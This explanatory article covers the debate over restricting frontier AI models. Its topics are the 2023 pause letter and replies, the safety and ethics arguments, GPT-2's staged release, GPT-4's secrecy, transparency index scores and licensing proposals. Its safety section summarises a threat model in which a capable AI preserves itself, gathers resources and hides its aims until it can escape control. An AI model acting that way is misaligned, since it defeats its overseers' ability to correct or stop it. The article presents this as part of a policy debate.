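# Restricting Frontier AI: Safety, Transparency and the Concentration of Power

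## The two positions and the 2023 dispute over a pause

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The debate over restricting them concerns who may build them, who may hold copies of them, and how much the public may learn about them. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers it learns from data, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private.

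Two groups of researchers have argued over these choices at least since 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model. AI safety researchers worry chiefly about catastrophic misuse of advanced AI or loss of human control over it, and many want frontier models limited to a few well-secured, supervised developers. Many AI ethics researchers, whose field is chiefly concerned with present harms, accountability, labour, discrimination and who holds power over AI, answer that such restrictions entrench the companies that already dominate the field and hide their work from the public. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) attributed the difference between the fields mostly to emphasis, and noted that his own work was mostly on the safety side.

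### The letter and the reply

The best-known exchange between the two groups began in late March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the labs could not agree on one quickly, governments were to impose it. The labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. It also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, certification, liability for harm, and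 public money for safety research.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague, so the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power. A pause could then cover runs above some limit. Later laws used the same idea to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

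Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR Institute, 2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. The Future of Life Institute had cited their critique of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in the first footnote of its letter. They accused the Future of Life Institute of ignoring harms already under way: worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force companies to label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and be accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for the people these systems affect, including immigrants subject to automated border surveillance, artists, gig workers,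 and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

The two texts overlap more than their tone suggests. Gebru and her colleagues endorsed watermarking and quoted with approval the institute's line that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", adding that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not make them either. On the day of their reply, the institute published answers to its critics that listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and the concentration of economic power as harms that any AI system can cause. Mitchell still questioned the institute's motives. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported her complaint that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", and noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

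The two sides disagreed, however, over who should be able to examine the labs. The Future of Life Institute wanted independent experts to audit them. This is a form of privileged access, in which a developer opens information or systems to chosen examiners, usually under confidentiality. Gebru and her colleagues wanted public transparency, meaning information that anyone can read and check. An auditor inside a company may see far more than any published document contains, but a journalist or a content moderator with a grievance cannot check what the auditor saw. Both approaches differ from gated access, which allows only organisations approved by the developer or a government to use a model. Those customers may learn nothing about how the company made it.

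The demands are partly compatible. A developer can keep its weights secure and still publish where its training data came from and how it treated the people who labelled the data. Disclosing the architecture is harder to reconcile with security, because a detailed description also helps a rival or hostile state build something similar.

The institute said that it was addressing "a very small pool of actors", so the pause would have restricted only the leading developers. But it would have left their existing products on the market, and the institute thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. OpenAI would have kept selling GPT-4 while nobody trained a stronger model. The letter was not a plan to entrench a few companies or to loosen their hold, and the argument over restriction has to rest on more than this one proposal.

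### The safety argument, step by step

The case for a few secured developers goes further than the letter did. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Frontier models have, or will soon have, capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, through deliberate misuse or through a system that escapes human control. (Empirical.)
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without supervision and remove its safeguards. (Empirical.)
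3. Once copies of the weights have spread, nobody can recall them. (Empirical.)
4. Wide access therefore adds serious danger beyond what existing tools and information already allow, and defenders with the same access cannot cancel it out. (Empirical.)
5. A few secured, supervised developers can keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, and under control, better than many developers can. (Empirical.)
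6. Avoiding an irreversible catastrophe justifies a real loss of openness, competition and speed. (A value judgement.)

The conclusion is that only a few secured and supervised developers should build and hold frontier models. In this debate, a secure lab is a developer or facility protected well enough to keep capable attackers from stealing its weights. The added danger in the fourth premise is called marginal risk.

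The 2023 dispute was mostly about dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model built to design medicines could generate biochemical weapons instead. Häggström argued about loss of control. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so it would be bizarre if the human brain were the best possible design. He concluded that machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world are possible. He was less certain about when such machines would arrive, but noted that estimates had shrunk from decades to single-digit years, especially among people close to the leading labs.

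Häggström relied on two theses about such a machine's motives. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not care about people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources, and hide its aims while it is weak. He conceded that none of this is proven like a mathematical theorem, but he thought the argument strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

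Many ethics researchers reject the argument at this point. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects more mildly that the dangers will not be sudden, so people will see them coming and have time to change course. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since given the sceptics some support about the models of 2023. In September 2026 he called for slower frontier development, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes his view that the earlier models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He meant this as a reason to slow down now, but it also implies that the 2023 letter called for a halt well before there were any systems of the kind its signatories feared, though they might call that the right time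 to ask.

Strong security at AI developers can prevent theft and limit misuse, but it does not by itself help a developer control its own model. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute complained that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Anyone who accepts this has a much stronger reason to stop training than to let three or four well-guarded companies continue.

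Critics also dispute the security argument. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai site in defence of open-source models, argues that restriction will not stop everyone it is meant to stop. Actors with enough money can train their own models, and unscrupulous ones can obtain existing models through blackmail, bribery or theft. The richest and least scrupulous groups would then have the strongest technology, and could become more powerful than any state. If copied weights cannot be recalled, that also counts against restriction, because a single theft would undo it while the law-abiding public still went without access.

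### The ethics argument, step by step

Gebru and her colleagues did not write out a full chain in 2023. They charged the companies with "rapidly centralizing power" and named that concentration as a harm in its own right. Concentration of power here means that control over AI, with the money and political influence it brings, rests with few companies, states or people. The argument from restriction to that outcome needs these steps:

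1. Licences, security duties and closed weights raise the cost of building frontier models, and shut out those who cannot pay it or win approval. (Empirical.)
2. The leading companies can bear the cost, so restriction leaves them with fewer rivals. (Empirical.)
3. When developers keep models and data to themselves, outsiders can examine less, and they examine it on the developers' terms. (Empirical.)
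4. Companies with few rivals and little outside scrutiny gain influence over the rules meant to bind them. (Empirical.)
5. People whom the systems harm then have little chance of finding out why, contesting the decision or winning redress. (Empirical.)
6. Those whom a technology affects should have a say in it, and unaccountable power is wrong even in well-meaning hands. (A value judgement.)

The conclusion is that restrictions that leave control with the leading companies deepen the problem, and that regulation should instead require disclosure and hold builders liable. Critics call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests, as in the fourth step.

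Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* argues that regulation would be expensive to comply with and would probably preserve the leading companies' position against start-ups. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were both pushing for such rules as a protection against criminals and terrorists. But the essay also reports that the large American companies lobbied in Brussels to exempt their general-purpose models from the tightest European rules. They would be unlikely to seek an exemption if regulation simply benefited incumbents. They seem to want to choose which rules they face, which fits the worry about capture better than the worry about cost.

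How much a restriction reduces competition also depends on its design. A duty that applies only above a high compute threshold leaves small developers alone and is a barrier only to companies hoping to become the next frontier leader. Safety researchers can fairly argue that few organisations could afford to compete at that level anyway, and ethics researchers can fairly reply that they object to this very situation and that a licence would make it official.

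A legislature could make the claim about scrutiny false more easily than the other claims. The case for guarding weights does not depend on secrecy about data, labour or test results, so a law could require both tight security and wide disclosure. Restriction would then no longer lead to unaccountable power by preventing scrutiny, although the power itself may remain.

The two value premises are harder to settle with evidence. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the dispute partly to different moral outlooks. It describes the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. It describes the ethics agenda as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving special weight to the people who already carry most of the burdens. The paper also traces the dispute to a factual disagreement. Safety researchers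 generally expect that uncontrollable autonomous systems will one day be possible, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who moves from one estimate to the other will usually also change their mind about how urgent the problem is, how much money it deserves and what regulation is proportionate, even if their values stay the same.

### Allies with other aims, and doubts inside each camp

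Several groups agree with the ethics researchers about restriction, but for different reasons. Companies that release open-weight models, or earn money from hosting them, have a commercial interest in fewer limits. Competition advocates want more rivals in the market, but those rivals could still exploit data workers and discriminate against job applicants. The fast.ai essay bases its case on open inquiry and broad participation. In September 2026 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, called for a frontier where open and closed models both thrive and which is not controlled by "a handful of entities". Many ethics researchers could endorse that statement if it came from someone else. One person can also belong to more than one of these groups. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company whose business is hosting open models, when she criticised the pause.

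Schneier on Security distinguishes three camps by what they want: safety "doomsayers", ethics "reformers", and "warriors" who cite national security or commercial rivalry. The essay sides mostly with the reformers, but its remedy comes from the tradition of limiting corporate power. It proposes enforcing the rules known to work on large companies and building a publicly directed AI project to compete with the private ones.

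The safety camp is also divided. The Future of Life Institute says it "opposes extreme power concentration", and some safety researchers now study how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. They think that putting all frontier work in a few secured labs could prevent one catastrophe but risk another. On the ethics side, some researchers doubt that open weights disperse power much, because a downloaded model still needs chips and data centres to run at scale, and the same few companies own most of those. Publishing weights may let more people use a model without changing who controls the industry.

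Bristow and colleagues write that disagreements over some questions, including open-source models and the power of AI companies, do not fit into two camps. They also found that both camps want strong regulation, support many of the same policies, and doubt that the companies take responsibility seriously.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and her colleagues made another charge in 2023 that is easy to confuse with the argument about power. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias and apocalypses. The charge spread after 30 May, when Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics found it suspicious that company heads had signed. The editors of *Nature*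 soon took up the complaint, writing, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes this passage in order to dispute it.

Häggström explained why it is not obvious whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms, which is an empirical question. If society has a fixed amount of attention for the consequences of AI, attention to extinction leaves less for problems such as discrimination. But alarm about extinction might increase the total, and present harms could then receive more attention too. He cited indicators suggesting that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, though too many other causes were at work to say why. He also cited an experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. He considered none of this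 evidence conclusive.

The largest direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists in Zurich ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits, each in five headlines with short lead texts, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

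Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. P values, adjusted for multiple testing, are in brackets, and those below 0.05 are by convention statistically significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
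|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

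Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it slightly. In the third study, whichever headlines participants had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

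In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which suggests some distraction, though the result just misses significance after adjustment. The third study did not find this difference. That is reassuring, but the third study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement, whereas the second gave them one at random from each category. Hoes and Gilardi fairly concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was a little more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement than in the paper's title, saying that the long-term discussion is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

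The experiments only measured opinions after one short reading, among people on a paid survey platform who had already seen a year of headlines about extinction. In the main test, participants could report more worry about one issue without reporting less about another, whereas legislators have to divide limited time and foundations limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not test effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The critics of 2023 had most reason to care about these institutional effects.

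Some evidence suggests that extinction grips the public less than either side assumed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, whereas talk of jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. Several of them work for organisations that run campaigns or advise on policy, so they have a professional interest in which message works.

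The ethics argument about restriction does not depend on the distraction claim, because none of the argument's six premises mentions what the public worries about. Even if the public were fully alert to discrimination, four companies could still hold the frontier models and let nobody outside examine them.

### Gebru's position in autumn 2026

Gebru has since put more weight on control. In a November 2026 interview that Duran (2026) published as *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she described the 2023 letter as one in a series that wealthy men issue every few years. In her reading, their message is that the technology brings utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She still denies the premise about capability, saying that "magical machine gods don't exist". She tied the latest warnings to OpenAI and Anthropic's planned stock-market listings and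 to the defence contracts they want, and then said that the companies were using the same warnings as an excuse not to list. A motive that explains both listing and not listing is difficult to test, and some of the people who signed in 2023 had no shares to sell. But her reading does not require bad faith. People who sincerely believe that only careful people should control a dangerous technology, and that they are careful themselves, will still gather power.

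Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports at second hand on a later CNN interview, in which Gebru argued that governments do not help society by treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. She saw a danger that decisions would be removed from public debate altogether, and urged citizens to take part in deciding which systems to build, who is accountable for them and what limits to set. Since she wants citizens to help set limits, Gebru does not oppose restriction as such, only letting developers or security services write the rules. She received the Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her criticism of concentrated power in the AI sector.

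One can also share her objection about power without sharing her doubts about capability. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, but still asked why the head of the company then winning that race should help set its speed.

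## What developers publish about their models, from GPT-2 to 2026

Ethics researchers argue that restricting frontier models leaves outsiders with less to examine. How much less depends on what developers publish about the models they restrict. Since 2019, some developers have cited safety as a reason for publishing less, but outsiders often cannot tell how much it influenced the decision.

### GPT-2's staged release

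On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the weights, training code and dataset. It published a paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also repeated a statement from its 2018 Charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

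OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to keep their number small at first while the field discussed what to publish. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, the company switched to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. Selected research partners received the larger versions early.

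| Month (2019) | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a small part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release process, a standard contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's output |

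The partners found that text from GPT-2 could deceive people. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four extremist positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

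OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). It had "seen no strong evidence of misuse" by then, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Readers in the Cornell research rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

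It is hard to say whether the delay did any good. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for more than two months and wrote almost as convincingly, so the lack of known misuse suggests that the danger was small from the start. But OpenAI's detector caught only about 95 per cent of GPT-2's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone, so careful propagandists might have gone unnoticed.

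The delay was also short. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized model. Two master's students at Brown University then published one before OpenAI released its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no earlier experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of a similar model and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description of its sources. Google provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tested. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best tool for countering machine-written text.

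OpenAI had expected replication, so the students disproved only the stronger claim that secrecy could delay the technology for long. People kept using the students' substitute for the missing dataset after the dispute ended, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put its downloads at close to 500,000 a month.

Other researchers objected on principle. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that society should restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but publicise deceptive ones. His example was photo editing, which did great harm under Stalin, when few people knew that photographs could be faked, and does much less now that Photoshop is well known. He also thought withholding GPT-2 would weaken a culture in which researchers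 check and build on each other's code. He wrote that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date in the near future.

Zhang's argument applies better to fake news than to spam, since even a sceptical reader has to delete spam. It also supports openness less as models improve. Once a model can help someone make a weapon, it belongs at least partly with the destructive technologies that Zhang himself would restrict.

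A staged release also depends on keeping unreleased weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-4 and the two reasons for secrecy

OpenAI disclosed much less when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It omits further details of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, the amount of training computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons, but did not explain which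 reason applied to which detail or set a date for publishing any of them.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, that OpenAI was secretive mainly to keep rivals from copying its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. But in an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," and based his case on how powerful he expected AI to become.

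An outsider cannot separate the profit motive from the safety motive by looking at what OpenAI withheld. A company that cared only about profit would hide the architecture, data and training method from rivals, and one that cared only about safety would hide the same details from malicious developers. Both might give safety as the reason, since it sounds better than profit.

Publishing a model does not reveal the developer's motive either. In October 2022 Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release an open model about as capable as GPT-3, the company's 2020 model. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email became public only through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced it almost four years after Altman sent it. Such evidence can show a developer's motive, but it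 usually becomes public too late to affect the decision.

Kahn noted that OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's carbon footprint. That figure could help a rival estimate how much computation the company had used, but it is hard to see how it would help a criminal. OpenAI did promise to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness, but this would give access to a selected few rather than the public.

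### Measuring what companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have counted companies' disclosures since October 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which others build products, and many are well behind the frontier. The researchers assess each company on one flagship model and award it a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. With the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they hoped to encourage companies to share more and to show over time which ones did.

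The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used 34 indicators for the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 for the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 for its use and effects afterwards. One indicator, for example, covers how the company paid the people who produced its main sources of new human-made data, where they worked and what protections they had.

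Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A final score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into dealing with the researchers.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
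|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | 7 companies themselves, the researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Meta scored highest in 2023 and Amazon lowest, with 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while Midjourney and xAI shared that year's lowest score, 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists no later edition. The 2025 scores apply to models that were flagships in May of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they are a poor guide to what the same companies disclose about their late-2026 models.

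Wan and colleagues write that the progress of 2024 has reversed. The average scores alone cannot show this, because the researchers changed the indicators. Of those used in 2025, 55 were new and 36 were altered versions of older ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Others became easier to meet, because a company now has to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them.

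The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they searched for public information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 developers for reports and used those from 14. The reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, so the rise from 37 to 58 reflected both the new method and real disclosure. In 2025 only 7 of 23 companies agreed to report.

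Individual companies give better, though still imperfect, evidence of decline. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI. Meta submitted its own report in both years, but Mistral did so only in 2024, which probably accounts for part of its fall. The clearest case is AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer whose overall score was among the highest in 2025. It published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and no change in the scoring explains the omission.

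Comparisons within one edition are safer, and the differences are large. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources that went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much a company chooses to value it. That is partly right, but IBM also had less reason for secrecy. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, it had fewer secrets worth stealing than OpenAI or Google, and its model was less likely to be dangerous. Its score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but not that a frontier developer could safely do the same. The researchers also found that developers disclosed the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most.

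### Who would benefit from disclosure

The index counts every indicator equally, so a developer earns as much for publishing terms of use as for explaining how data workers are treated. For the dispute about restriction, who could use the information matters more. The table gives a judgement on this for five kinds of information, assuming a frontier model capable of serious harm.

| Information | Help to an attacker | Help to a rival | Value to the public |
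|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low for a list of sources, higher for the data itself | High | High |
| Data workers' pay and conditions | None | Low | High |
| Energy and water use | None | Some | High |
| Safety test results | Low for the findings, high for some prompts and answers | Low | High |
| Model weights | High | High | Disputed |

Companies disclose very little about their training data. On average they earned 15 per cent of the points for describing the data's size, languages and subject matter and for letting others examine or rebuild it. Eight of the 13 earned none. Wan and colleagues attribute some of this silence to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Fear of being sued is a separate motive from safety and competition, and companies have good reason not to mention it.

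Most attackers would gain little from a list of sources, though someone who knew which websites a developer copies could try to plant harmful text there. Rivals would learn more from how the developer filters and mixes the data. The Brown students knew where GPT-2's text came from but could only guess how OpenAI had cleaned it. The data shows the public whose work and personal information went into a model. It also helps people judge how far to trust the model's test scores, because the model may have seen the questions in training. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

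The safety case for secrecy is weakest for labour. Knowing what a company pays data workers does not help anyone misuse its model. The treatment of these workers was also one of the first complaints Gebru and her colleagues made in 2023. The instructions given to the workers are more sensitive, because they could show a rival how a developer shapes its model's behaviour and show an attacker which requests the model has been taught to refuse. The index scores pay and instructions separately, and a developer could publish what it pays while keeping the instructions secret.

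Energy use is almost as harmless to disclose, but a rival who knows how much electricity a training run consumed and which chips the developer used can estimate the amount of computation. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main environmental figures in 2025. Meta reported that training had caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, then put the total at zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy. Some companies instead publish the footprint of an average query, but most of them do not say how many queries they serve, so outsiders cannot work out the total. The public would learn more from a company's yearly total than from a per-query average, and publishing that total would help rivals less than publishing a figure for each training run.

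The public has a strong interest in knowing whether a model can help make a biological weapon and whether its safeguards work. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores attract customers, while published evidence of a risk could help someone who later sues the company.

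Publishing the full details of a test can be dangerous. Questions about making a pathogen, together with the model's best answers, might serve as a manual. To earn a point for a reproducible risk test, a company must publish the test's code and prompts, and only IBM did. For weapons tests, a careful developer should withhold these details and accept the lower score. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in 2019, when it published its detector for GPT-2's text to help researchers and acknowledged that the release would also help people evade detection.

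Weights help an attacker most, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, and they give a rival a finished product. The dispute over open-weight models is about whether the weights' value to independent researchers and small developers justifies this. Developers that publish their weights do not necessarily disclose more overall. Writer, which sells access to its model and keeps the weights private, was among the three highest scorers for disclosure in 2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba published their weights and scored only 32 and 26.

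Safety researchers can argue for withholding more than this item-by-item comparison suggests. A developer can publish a withheld detail later but cannot take back a published one. Details that look harmless alone may also together show others how to build a model, just as hardware, training time and energy use together reveal the scale of a training run. Missing details might also delay imitators for longer now than in 2019, when a mistake in copying GPT-2 could waste at most about $50,000 of computing. Even a short delay has some value if a hostile state or a careless company would be the first to catch up.

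Ethics researchers can reply that this covers only a small part of what companies withhold. Even on a generous count, fewer than twenty of the 100 indicators concern weights, code, architecture, computation, training methods, reproducible tests or security. The rest concern matters such as wages, water use, government contracts, complaints and whistleblower protection. A company may have good reason to hide its architecture, but that reason does not justify hiding these, whatever the disclosure laws now in force in California and the European Union require.

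Some companies already accept a version of this argument for the security of their model weights, where secrecy would seem most natural. One indicator covers how a developer protects its weights against theft. Eight of the 13 companies answered adequately, and Wan and colleagues believe that answering in the detail they require weakens security little, if at all. Anthropic and Google both earned the point, although they cite security when they decline to disclose other things.

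## Licences for frontier developers and the disclosure laws that followed

A company that discloses voluntarily can stop at any time. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4 with almost no technical detail, 24 researchers proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) that governments should require frontier developers to report on their models, and perhaps decide which models they may release. The researchers gave three reasons for special rules: developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, they struggle to stop people from misusing it once it is on the market, and the model can spread quickly to people who ignore its safeguards.

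Under the proposal, government, industry and outside groups would write safety standards together and update them often. Developers would register with a regulator and report on their work, and the law would protect employees who reported concerns. At a minimum, the standards would make developers assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine it, and keep watching for new risks afterwards. The results would determine whether and how the developer could release the model.

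The paper listed several ways to enforce the standards. Companies could seek voluntary certification, though the researchers doubted that this would be enough; an authority could find and punish breaches; or the state could license the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. Licensing gives officials more power than punishing breaches does, because they can refuse permission without showing that a developer did anything wrong. If only deployment required a licence, a company could still train any model and use it internally. Requiring a licence for development too would cover models that thieves might steal before release, but it would also let officials decide who may compete at the frontier at all.

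Anderljung and colleagues wanted the rules to cover models that could have dangerous capabilities, not only those known to have them, because several of the duties apply before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. They suggested using a very large amount of training computation as an initial test for identifying these models. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and that no model then on the market seemed to pose the severe risks they had in mind.

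Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, which critics of regulatory capture noticed at once. But the paper says that not every author endorsed every claim, and it warns against overregulation as well as delay.

### Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published by fast.ai, began as a critical review of this paper. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning and publishes free software for it. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made impossible to misuse. He concluded that a regulator who insists on safe models will end up allowing the public only a narrow service, such as a chat window, while the full model stays inside the company.

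People inside the company can retrain the model for any purpose, study its internal workings, and use it to build the next model faster than anyone outside could. Howard expected this advantage to grow with each generation of models, and to leave even the government dependent on what the company chose to reveal. A licence would make the problem worse, because a newcomer would need permission to match the leaders, and the board granting licences could become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

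He also thought the state could not enforce the rules without intolerable surveillance. The chips that train models also run computer games, so volunteers could pool their home computers over the internet to train a model, and the state would have to monitor those computers too. This objection has mattered less than he expected, because frontier developers still train their models in very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

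Howard wanted to regulate the use of AI instead. In his view, a model only calculates numbers until somebody uses it, so training one cannot be harmful. Under his proposal, anyone who applied a model in medicine or another risky field would be liable for any harm that resulted, and anyone who connected one to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments could also secure the equipment an attacker needs, such as machines that print DNA.

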